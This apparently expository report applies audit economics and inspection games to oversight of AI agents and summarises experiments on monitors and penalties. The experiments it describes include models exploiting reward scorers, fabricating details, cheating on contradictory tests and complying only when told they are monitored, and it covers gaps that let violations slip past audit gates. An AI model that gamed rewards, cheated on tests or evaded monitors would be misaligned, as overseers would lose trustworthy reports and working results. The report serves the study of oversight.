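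Das and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, a principal who tries to save money by looking at all the claims before deciding how many to audit can't guarantee a better result than the best fixed policy would give. The assumptions are that the principal knows how common each type is and that people respond only to the audit rates they actually face. A fixed policy can then produce any behaviour that an adaptive one can.

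One assumption is that penalties rise at most in proportion to payments. Repaying the money plus a fixed fee satisfies this, as when Virginia charges drivers an unpaid toll plus an administrative fee. The other assumption is that each person is too small a part of the population to change the overall pattern of claims. Thousands of runs of the same AI model might not satisfy this, since a single training update can change how all of them behave at once.

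When a principal can run only a fixed number of audits, each additional person who cheats lowers the chance of catching the others. This problem does not arise when the principal can run as many audits as it is willing to pay for. Suppose 100 people can claim payments of 1, 2 or 3, the penalty for falsely claiming 3 is 4.5, and the principal can run only 22 audits. If everyone claims 3, each person faces a 22% chance of an audit, so a false claim is still worth 2.01 on average (3 − 0.22 × 4.5), slightly more than claiming 2. Nobody then has a reason to change their claim, however the principal assigns its audits. A principal with a fixed team of reviewers could face the same difficulty if many AI agents began to cheat at once.

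Das and colleagues also assume that the principal collects the penalties as income. A principal who subtracts reward from a model in training receives nothing, so the paper's calculations of total welfare are a closer guide. In those calculations, payments and penalties cancel out, leaving the value of the outcomes minus the cost of audits. In the simulations, the policy that maximises total welfare audits less and tolerates more false claims than the policy that maximises the principal's own utility.

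### Making false claims less profitable

The principal can also save on audits by reducing the gain from a lie. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, asks how to divide a limited sum when some people may exaggerate what they are owed. A liar who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty, so the lowest audit rate that deters lying is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

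Suppose two people each have a certified claim of $10, one of them also claims an extra $20, and there is $30 to divide. Dividing it in proportion to the claims gives the larger claimant $22.50. Without the extra claim, that person would have received $10, so exaggerating gains them $12.50. Ertemel's preferred rule gives everyone the same amount up to the size of their claim, so the larger claimant receives $20 and gains only $10 by exaggerating. With a $10 penalty, the required audit rate falls from at least 56% to 50%. Ertemel proves that this rule always needs the fewest audits among rules that treat equal claims equally, pay nobody more than they claim and leave no money unused. The proof covers only cases with two possible claim sizes and audits that make no mistakes.

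Auditing competing claims together can also help. In one of Ertemel's examples, two people are both lying, and each would receive 1 by being honest. If the principal audits each independently half the time, a liar receives 1.25 on average, because a liar receives more when an audit catches only the other one. Auditing both half the time and neither the other half costs the same and reduces a liar's average to 1.

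*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a principal who divides a resource among agents but can audit only some of them. The principal's best plan is to randomly audit selected agents and also adjust what agents receive, giving up some of its preferred allocation so that the available audits are sufficient.

Some claims don't need checking because they would not change a decision. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies a principal who must accept or reject a proposal using information from people with their own interests. No money changes hands, so the only penalty for a lie is to decide against the liar. Under the best rule, people can vote or make a specific claim, and the principal gives a specific claim less weight the more it costs to check. The principal then verifies only the claims that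 change the decision. For example, if a coding agent reports that its change makes a program 20% faster, the principal has to test that figure only if the change would be rejected without it.

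## When the auditor also responds to incentives

The audit rates calculated so far deter faking only if someone keeps auditing. Suppose the principal in the coding example pays a reviewer a bonus for each fake they find. At an audit rate of 12.5% the agent stops faking, so the reviewer finds nothing and earns no bonuses. The reviewer then has a reason to skim or skip runs, and once the agent learns that nobody is checking, it benefits from faking again. A principal that does its own audits also has a reason to stop, because it spends $2,500 on audits for every 1,000 runs and finds no fakes.

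Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, described this cycle with drivers and police. When the police enforce the speed limit, drivers stop speeding. The police then stop enforcing it to save the expense, so drivers speed again and the police resume enforcement. In every combination of these choices, one side would do better by switching.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to AI, with an agent they call the solver and an auditor that has its own rewards. The dollar amounts below are illustrative, like the rest of the coding example.

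| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | What the agent gains from a fake (g in the earlier formulas) | 1 reward unit |
| r_A | The agent's reward if it passes an audit or nobody audits it | 0 units |
| r_M | The agent's reward if an audit catches it | −10 units |
| r_catch | The auditor's reward for catching a fake | $200 |
| r_audit | What an audit costs the auditor | $20 |
| r_fp | What the auditor loses by auditing an honest run | $25 |

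The penalty F is r_A − r_M, which is 10 units here. Audits in this basic model always reveal the truth, so r_fp is a charge for auditing an honest agent, not for wrongly accusing one.

By the earlier deterrence condition, now with a detection probability of 1 instead of 0.8, the agent does equally well by faking or being honest at an audit rate of

p = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 1 / 10 = 10%.

The auditor makes a similar calculation. If the agent is honest in a share q of runs, an audit brings the auditor, on average,

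(1 − q) × r_catch − q × r_fp − r_audit.

When this amount is positive, the auditor audits everything, and the agent stops faking. When it is negative, the auditor audits nothing, and the agent always fakes. Neither situation lasts, so the only equilibrium is where the amount is zero:

q = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 180 / 225 = 80%.

The agent therefore fakes in one run in five, and the auditor examines one run in ten. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium, meaning that each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

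### The paradox of penalties

The agent's penalty determines how often the auditor audits, but it does not appear in the formula for how often the agent is honest. If the principal doubles the penalty to 20 units, the audit rate falls to 5% and the agent still fakes in 20% of runs. Agarwal and colleagues call this result by its established name, the "paradox of penalties". The larger penalty reduces faking at first, but audits then find less, so the auditor cuts back until faking is as common as before.

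| | Audit rate | Runs with a fake | Runs with an undetected fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty of 10 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| No commitment, penalty of 20 | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Commitment, penalty of 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Commitment, penalty of 20 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Without commitment, doubling the penalty leaves the principal slightly worse off. If each undetected fake costs $2,000, the harm rises from $360 to $380 per run, while the reduction in audits saves only $1 per run.

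If the principal can commit to auditing, it audits at the same rate but receives no fakes, because the audits continue whether or not they find anything. It pays $2 per run for audits and avoids $360 of harm. A larger penalty then saves money, as in Becker's analysis. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a matching result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections, such as one checking for diverted nuclear material. If the inspector can commit to the random strategy it would use in equilibrium, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain.

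A principal who can't commit can reduce faking by raising the auditor's reward for a catch. Doubling it from $200 to $400 cuts fakes from 20% of runs to about 11%. Cutting them to 1% would take a reward of $4,475. The principal would then pay about $4.50 per run in rewards on average, only slightly more than the $4 it pays when 20% of runs are fake, because the auditor would rarely collect.

Such large rewards are a problem when audits make mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to an auditor who earns the reward whenever an audit finds a violation, rightly or wrongly. If audits wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, any reward above $875 makes it worthwhile for the auditor to check every run of an agent that never fakes, and every violation it reports will be false.

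### How well the paradox holds up

Tsebelis aimed his argument at Becker and other economists who treated enforcement as a fixed probability. The chance of meeting the police depends on whether people speed, unlike the chance of rain, which does not depend on whether they carry umbrellas. He called overlooking this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who found a footprint and realised he was not alone. By the same logic, rewarding people for obeying the law would not reduce crime either, because the police would respond by enforcing less.

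He also argued that the result doesn't need highly rational players. The two sides would reach the same rates if each knew only its own payoffs, or if each switched to whatever had recently given it a higher payoff. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) obtained the same result with uncertainty on both sides and with more than two strategies.

His critics questioned the set-up of the game. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), a published debate, William Bianco objected that police and public meet repeatedly, not just once, and Peter Ordeshook objected that a two-player game is too simple. In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first. They also found that when both sides move at once, it holds only if the choices are discrete, such as auditing or not auditing, and the change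 in payoffs is small enough. In the coding example, cutting the penalty from 10 units to 0.9 would be too large a change, because no audit rate would then deter the agent and its behaviour would change.

Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that even in a version of the game where the inspector moves first, giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations.

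Heiko Rauhut tested the theory in the laboratory in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) and *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). Agarwal and colleagues summarise these and other experiments as finding that heavier punishment reduces inspection, as the theory predicts, but that offenders also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties therefore deter people even without commitment, though part of the effect is lost because inspectors inspect less often. One plausible reason is that people react to the penalty they can see before they work out how inspectors will respond to it. Whether AI models in training do the same has to be tested separately.

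### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model for programming, as solver and auditor. For each programming problem, the solver either wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor read the problem and the code, then either abstained or wrote one test that it expected the code to fail. The researchers ran the code against known tests to see who was right. They called any wrong solution a hallucination, so the experiment measured errors rather than deliberate cheating.

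The researchers scored each outcome by its value to the principal: 1 for a correct solution, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, and −1 for a wrong one that the auditor missed. They used these scores only to choose among eight sets of training rewards, some harsher on the solver's mistakes and others more generous to an auditor that looked for bugs. In each of 80 rounds, a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and favours those that have worked best, picked one set. The solver trained on those rewards while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained while the solver stayed fixed. The resulting score on separate tasks informed the next choice.

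| Training method | Wrong solutions, as a share of all answers to held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Rewards chosen anew each round | 28.6% |
| One default set of rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Simple rewards of 0 or 1 throughout | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The solver started at 61.9%, so only the changing rewards made much difference. The result was 52% below the best baseline, the fixed default rewards. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the simple fixed rewards.

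Nearly all of this improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every held-out task, it failed 58% of the time, close to the baselines, and on LiveCodeBench it failed 85% of the time, close to the untrained model. It had become better at abstaining on tasks it would get wrong. When forced to answer the LiveCodeBench tasks it had abstained on, it was wrong 99% of the time. But abstaining meant that it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems in total than the model trained with simple fixed rewards. Its overall score for the principal was also lower, partly because a wrong answer that the auditor catches scores more than an abstention.

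Selective abstention is hard to train. A solver trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, abstained on 97.5% of held-out tasks and on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. Its hallucination rate fell to almost zero because it attempted almost nothing. Training with an auditor and changing rewards avoided this problem.

With the default rewards fixed throughout, the auditor instead learned to abstain, doing so 99.7% of the time in a check after 46 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a direct instance of the inspection problem, because the auditor had less reason to look as the solver improved. That explanation is probably incomplete, since about 60% of the solver's held-out answers were still wrong at the end of training. The auditor lost 2 units for an invalid test and 1 for a test that failed correct code, but nothing for abstaining on wrong code, so abstaining may have been the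 safest policy however well the solver performed.

### Why the rewards keep changing

In principle, the designers could choose rewards that produce any combination of honesty and auditing they want at equilibrium. But models in training may never settle at an equilibrium, so the designers did not aim for a fixed one. If the auditor checks slightly too often, the solver becomes more honest, the auditor then checks less, and the two can keep cycling. This is a problem for Tsebelis's claim that players who simply adapt will reach the equilibrium rates.

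The principal would most like an honest solver with little auditing, but that state is not an equilibrium. Because training changes a model gradually, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards may still be able to hold the solver and auditor near that state, as long as it doesn't adjust the rewards too quickly. In a comparison with one run of each, 40 rounds of longer training gave better results than 160 rounds of shorter training, probably because frequent changes left the models too little time to adapt before the controller evaluated the rewards.

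The experiment gives better evidence for varying the rewards than for the algorithm that chose them. Over the 80 rounds, the algorithm used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, about as evenly as random choice would. Its final ratings of the eight were almost equal, with the default set in third place. The comparison did not include a run that switched between the sets at random, which would have shown whether the algorithm's choices mattered.

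Each main result also comes from a single training run, and results can vary a lot with random starting conditions. Programming tasks give unusually clear feedback because tests can show whether code works. A larger model working for hours with many tools might find ways to mislead the auditor that a 7-billion-parameter model writing short programs could not. The method still worked in one run with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor, which is modest evidence that the auditor need not be as large as the solver.

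### Making the audit rate credible

A principal can take the choice of what to audit away from the auditor. Software can select 12.5% of runs at random, at a rate nobody may lower after a month with few violations, and the principal can pay the auditor for each audit regardless of what it finds. The number of audits then doesn't depend on how many violations turn up. Handing audits to a separate supervisor can have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic models in which a principal who cannot commit restores commitment by paying someone else to monitor, though the supervisor and the agent may then collude.

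A fixed schedule guarantees that audits happen, but not that the auditor does them carefully. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but did not test, a second check to address this. The auditor screens every answer, and a more reliable and more expensive judge, such as a person, reviews all the answers the auditor flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is drawn after the solver and the auditor have finished, and is kept hidden from both. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor can't do well simply by flagging nothing.

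The judge reviews all the answers the auditor flagged but few of the others, so the answers it reviews are not a representative sample. If it reviews 10% of the answers the auditor passed, each one it reviews has to count ten times in any estimate of the overall error rate. An answer should not be recorded as correct merely because the judge never reviewed it.

Random review of the auditor's work reveals little when the agent is honest, because a careless auditor then has no violations to miss. The principal can plant some. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the economist David Rahman showed in 2012 that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring is costly and only the monitor knows what it saw. In the earlier example, auditing is worth the auditor's while if one run in five contains a fake. If the principal plants fakes in a fifth of the runs it sends to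 the auditor, the auditor will keep looking even if the agent never fakes. With a reward of $4,475 for each fake found, planting them in one run in a hundred would be enough.

The principal must make planted violations look real and keep them from taking effect. But it knows which runs contain them, so it can pay the large reward only for catching those. An auditor then gains nothing by inventing a violation in a particular honest run. The principal would still have to penalise false accusations, or the auditor could collect every reward by flagging every run.

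Paying for thoroughness also avoids a problem with counting finds, since a low count can mean either that the agent is honest or that the auditor is lazy. When the gain from faking varies from run to run, as in the earlier calculation, auditing either 5% or 25% of runs finds about 27 fakes per 1,000 runs at a penalty cap of 10. But the agent fakes in 67% of runs at the lower audit rate and in 14% at the higher one. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority that sees only the number of detected offenders. When several levels of monitoring produce the same number, the authority can get its monitor to adopt only the lowest. Heavier punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

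Rewards for enforcers also affect more than the outcome they target. Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, modelled a police officer who divides time between patrols and investigations. Changing the officer's incentives changed how many guilty and innocent people were punished, and how many of each were not. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, wrote that not much was known about the best way to reward individual auditors, or about how real organisations do it.

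A principal could also try to remove the conflict of interest. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust or oversee. If both share a reward that falls with safety violations and with oversight, some safe arrangement with the least possible oversight is stable, meaning neither side gains by switching to another safe policy. However, the human in their model can step in only when the agent asks, so the model suits an agent that makes honest mistakes better than one that gains by hiding what it did.

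Auditors can also check one another. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing skills, which are packages that extend what a language-model agent can do. Auditors vote on whether a skill is malicious. They earn a reward when their verdict matches the consensus and lose part of a deposit when it is wrong. If that loss is larger than the reward, and the reward is larger than any bribe, truthful voting is the only stable strategy for an auditor. In a 600-round simulation, dishonest auditors could not keep taking part, including those that voted falsely in half of their rounds.

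The payoffs in that analysis include bribes but not the effort of examining a skill. If most skills are harmless, an auditor who approves every skill without reading it will usually match the consensus. If most auditors did this, a careful one who found a malicious skill would be outvoted and could lose its deposit. The scheme could reward careful auditors by planting some skills already known to be malicious and comparing each auditor's verdict on them with the truth instead of with the other votes.

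## Frequent small penalties against rare large ones in training

If an auditor works carefully at any audit rate, Becker's reasoning implies that auditing 12.5% of the coding agent's runs with a penalty of 10 units has the same effect as auditing 1.25% with a penalty of 100, provided the agent cares only about averages. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who can either earn a credential or fake it. In that model too, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product.

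Training gradually changes a language model's weights using the reward for each answer rather than the average reward, so two sets of rewards with the same average could teach it different things. Wang and colleagues tested this by holding the average penalty (p × F) fixed and varying how often the penalty was applied.

### One expected penalty, three audit rates

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer written requests. They rewarded it using a small reward model, which is a model that scores answers. They used the average score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality.

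Without audits, the model learned to exploit the low-cost scorer's errors, and about 41% of the rise in its score had no matching rise in quality. It used more formatting, which the scorer overvalued. When the researchers asked about studies, laws and companies that didn't exist, it invented details 97% of the time, up from 83% before this training.

An audit replaced the low-cost score with the better one and subtracted F for each unit over the tolerance. Before training, only 10% of answers exceeded the tolerance.

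Three of the policies had p × F = 1. Each ran three times, for 600 updates of 512 answers. The audits used the better score during training, so that score was no longer a neutral measure of the result. Two other language models therefore compared each trained model's answers to 300 requests with answers from before training. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

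| Audits | Penalty per unit of excess | Audits per update | Win rate | Score gain without matching quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 10 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 26 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 102 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Random, 5%, better score only | none | 26 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted | 20 | 42 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Every answer, better score only | none | 512 | 0.757 | −26% |

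The last figure is negative because quality rose more than the low-cost score did.

Across the three policies with equal expected penalties, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). The researchers had decided in advance to count an interval entirely above zero as evidence that frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones. With rare audits and large penalties, the win rate was 0.672, barely above the 0.666 with no audits.

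Nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only 0.005. Results varied more between runs at 5% than at the other rates, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Rare penalties discouraged exploitation. At an audit rate of 2%, the share of the score gain not matched by better quality fell from 41% to 20%, about as far as it fell at 5%. On this measure, Becker's prediction holds between those two rates. But the answers from the model audited at 2% were hardly better, which suggests it learned to avoid what the scorer overvalued without learning much about what to do instead.

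### Why rare penalties taught less

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. An answer whose low-cost score exceeds the tolerance by half a unit receives an average penalty of 0.5 units under all three policies. But at an audit rate of 2%, it receives a penalty of 25 units one time in 50, while at 20% it receives 2.5 units one time in five. The standard deviation of the penalty is 3.5 units at the 2% rate and 1 unit at the 20% rate.

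The training method makes a rare penalty more disruptive because it compares each answer with the average of the other seven answers to the same request. If one answer receives a penalty of 25 units, each of the other seven looks about 3.6 units better by comparison. Training then favours those seven, even if they exploited the scorer just as much but were not audited. In the experiment, the lowest value any answer received from this comparison was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 20% and −28.7 at 2%, so a few penalised answers dominated the updates at the 2% rate.

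GRPO's rescaling would avoid such extremes. But if one answer in a group of eight were penalised and the other seven scored alike, a penalty of 25 units would have the same effect after rescaling as a penalty of 2.5. Auditing 2% of answers would then penalise exploitation only a tenth as much, on average, as auditing 20%.

Frequent audits might instead help because they make rewards more accurate. At an audit rate of 20%, ten times as many answers receive a more accurate score as at 2%. To test this, the researchers audited 5% of answers in one run and corrected their scores, but imposed no penalty. The win rate was 0.680, which was 0.014 higher than in training without audits. Adding the penalty at the same audit rate raised the gain to 0.043, so about a third of the gain came from more accurate scores and two thirds from the penalty.

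This control was run only at 5%, but its result also helps interpret the other rates. If better scores are worth less per audit as audits become more common, they can explain at most about 0.008 of the 0.037 rise between 2% and 5%. The noise explanation fits that part of the curve better. At 20% the two explanations are harder to separate. If the value of better scores grew in proportion to the number of audits, they alone would add 0.056 there, more than the 0.048 gain from audits and penalties together. Growth that fast is unlikely, because giving every answer the better score added only 0.091. A run at 20% without penalties would show how much the penalties still contribute when audits are common.

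### Targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing which answers to audit. A second low-cost scorer, built on a different family of models, scored each answer. The researchers audited an answer if the first scorer rated it higher than the second did by more than a fixed threshold.

The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of answers from the model as it was before training. As the model changed, the two scorers disagreed more often, and the share selected rose to 8.2%. This meant about 64% more audits than planned, whereas the number of random audits stayed fixed.

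Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any policy that audited only some answers, 0.731, and used fewer than half as many audits as the random policy at 20%. They raised the win rate by 0.0026 per thousand audits, about the same as the 0.0028 for random audits at 5%.

That comparison slightly favours random audits, because each additional audit brings a smaller gain. On the line fitted to the three random policies, a random audit rate of 8.2% would give a win rate of about 0.70. Targeting may therefore have an advantage for the same number of audits, though part of it could come from a higher expected penalty, since the answers most likely to exploit the scorer were also the most likely to be audited. The measured lead over random audits at 5% was 0.023, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so it could also be chance.

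The second scorer was much less useful as a direct source of reward. Using the lower of two low-cost scores as the reward produced a win rate of 0.614, worse than training with no audits. Penalising long answers produced a win rate of 0.604.

A model can also learn to stay under a fixed audit threshold. Tax researchers look for similar behaviour by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a level at which the rules change. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the gap between the two scorers. Just below the audit threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve would predict (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). With random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6% (interval −0.2% to 7.6%), so this is only weak evidence of avoidance. The share of answers audited also went up, so the model did not escape audits overall.

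The results may not carry over to larger models or to agents. All the models that the researchers trained to answer requests had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote single replies in English without using tools. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it receives one reward, so it would be even harder to tell from a rare penalty which step to change. Larger updates, however, would reduce the noise. With 5,120 answers per update instead of 512, a 2% audit rate would give about 100 audits per update, as many as the 20% policy had here.

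### Telling a deployed agent about audits

Unlike a model in training, a deployed agent with fixed weights can respond to audits only through what it reads. To behave as the deterrence condition assumes, it would have to work out its expected loss from the stated audit rate and penalty, and treat that loss as a reason not to cheat.

Scheurer and colleagues found early evidence that pressure can lead language models to cheat. In a simulated trading job, models deceived their users (cited in Ozer and Nti, 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*). Newer experiments use programming tasks in which a test contradicts the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave 60 such tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, and added one sentence to its instructions.

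| Added sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| An instruction not to write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The agent's success on ordinary versions of the tasks did not change. Each of the four sentences reduced cheating by more than chance would explain, but none stated an audit rate or a penalty, and the most effective one did not mention an audit. The notice about an AI reviewer also told the agent that cheating was unwelcome, so it may have worked by making the rule clear rather than by making the agent expect to lose something. That explanation fits the recording notice less well, because that notice named no rule.

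Other results suggest that the agent was not trying to avoid detection. In an earlier round with three Claude models, Ghosh asked for a final report after each run, and all 55 reports on runs with cheating disclosed it. In another test, the agent could use a command line that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used it, though four cases are too few to conclude much.

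Ozer and Nti found less effect from a similar warning. They told agents that a human auditor would review every file change, and ran 600 attempts at impossible tasks with five models. The reduction in cheating was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. Two Claude models never cheated, so the warning could only reduce cheating in the other three, which cheated in 65% to 86% of runs. In a later set of 280 runs, adding one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all seven models. As in Ghosh's experiment, a clear rule reduced cheating more than a warning about review.

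A warning can increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents in teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks there. When the instructions said that a human auditor reviewed the chat, 6.3% of agents broke this rule, compared with 3.2% without that warning. Most of the messages that broke the rule pointed out the contradictory test, and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report the problem to. Cheating on the tasks was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the monitored teams, but the researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test.

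Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, 2026) tested more directly whether models can work out what an audit rule implies. Five models chose among possible reports of how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. Under one rule, the auditor mostly checked the parts that the model called important. Each check lowered the expected score because the measurements were noisy, so a model could avoid the checks and the loss by calling every part unimportant. Under the other rule, the checks did not depend on the report, and an honest report had the best expected score.

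When a table listed the expected score for each report, the models nearly always chose the highest-scoring one, whether or not it was honest. Given only a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even when it scored best. A deployed agent may therefore respond poorly to a statement such as "2% of runs are audited". Stating the expected loss from a violation could work better, though choosing from a table is much simpler than resisting a shortcut during a long task.

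A stated personal stake may matter little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, told agents that their "bonus and continued employment" depended on showing success. Using the same model and computing budget, agents completed 87% of 60 tasks with the message and 90% without it, a difference well within chance. The test was weak because every agent could already complete three of the four kinds of task, and because the message concerned success, not rule-breaking. None of these experiments compared a small chance of a heavy penalty with a larger chance of a light one, so they don't show whether a prompted agent treats the two alike.

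Models also differ in how they respond to the same form of oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices for two competing sellers while a simulated regulator either logged their prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three forms of oversight and kept its prices just under the regulator's cap.

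Learning and reasoning can also combine. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to comply only when told that it is monitored, and models cite the reviewer and the consequences as their reasons for complying. A principal who trains an agent with audits must therefore also test it under instructions that mention no reviewer.

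## What starts an audit

In the coding example, a random draw picks the runs to audit. An audit can also start when a rule matches a command, a risk score is high, two checkers disagree, or the agent itself makes a report. The deterrence condition still applies, but p is now the probability that a run containing the violation sets off the trigger. If a trigger never responds to some kind of violation, p is zero for that kind and no penalty deters it.

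Random selection gives every violation the same probability p, including kinds nobody has thought of. It needs only a complete list of runs and a draw that the agent can't influence. But most of the audited runs will be honest. If one run in 1,000 contains a fake, auditing 12.5% of 10,000 runs costs $25,000 and finds about one of the ten fakes.

### A cheap rule before an expensive check

A fixed rule starts an audit whenever a run has a listed feature, such as an edit to a test file. The rule needs a log that records the feature, and it takes almost no effort to apply to every run. It misses violations that have none of the listed features.

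*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules before using a language model as auditor. The system examines actions before they take effect, so it is closer to prior approval than to an audit of a finished run, but it also has to choose what to examine. It logs the agent's operations and their results, the agent's reasoning and plans, and the data the agent exchanges with outside resources. The agent can't read or change the stored log.

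A "gate" of rules checks each action the agent is about to take. Some rules depend only on that action, such as the type of command or a pattern in its text. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by an outgoing transfer. When a rule matches, the auditing model reads the recent log and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system then blocks the action and stops the agent.

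The researchers did not write the rules by hand. The gate began with a single rule, which sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out, and the auditor began with general instructions. A language model then received statistics on which rules had fired, with examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless runs that it had flagged. From these it proposed new rules and new audit instructions together. The system kept a proposal only if it raised

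J = TPR − FPR − λ × C / C₀.

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the number of audit tokens used per run, and C₀ is that number for the starting version. The weight λ was 0.1, so halving token use from the starting level counted as much as flagging another 5% of harmful runs. Five rounds of tuning on 80 runs raised J from 0.325 to 0.829.

The final test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful. None of the tasks had appeared in the tuning.

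| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and flagged half as many harmless runs, but it missed more harmful ones. Before tuning, the gate sent most actions to the auditor but caught less than half as many harmful runs as the full audit. This suggests that the audit instructions matter as well as which actions are audited.

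Ten harmful runs were caught only by the full audit. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

The detection rate also depends on how refusals are counted. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused to process a log with harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections rest only on refusals. Without them, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, against 64.2% for the full audit. On a separate set of 74 runs, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, so a principal can't assume that the 5.9% false-alarm rate will hold elsewhere. In each of two simulated multi-agent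 systems, audits using the gate flagged all ten attacks and none of the ten harmless runs, with over 80% fewer tokens, but the tests were small and the attacks were obvious.

If the gate never responds to a certain kind of fake, the principal can still deter that fake by randomly auditing 12.5% of the runs the gate lets through, with the penalty capped at 10.

### Risk scores and disagreeing checkers

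A risk score ranks runs by how likely they are to contain a violation, and the principal audits the highest-ranked ones. The principal has to base the score on earlier audits, because it knows whether a run contained a violation only if someone audited it. If the principal audits only high-scoring runs, it never finds out when a low-scoring kind of run has become risky.

*Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models a principal who decides where to inspect while risks change without being observed. If the principal considers only the immediate return from each inspection, its past data are worthless. Unlike the auditor in the inspection game, a principal who also inspects to learn has a reason to keep inspecting when violations are rare, so agents break the rules less often.

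An audit can also start when two checkers disagree, as in Wang and colleagues' targeted audits. One of the accounts being compared can come from the agent itself. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) compares what a research agent produced with a summary of how it works, and uses independent evidence from running it to tell exploits from real successes.

The principal has to use both checkers on every run, and the checkers must make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 runs with ten fakes, they would disagree on about three fakes and 94 honest runs, and each fake would have a 4% chance of getting past both. If their errors always coincided, they would never disagree, and 20% of fakes would get past both.

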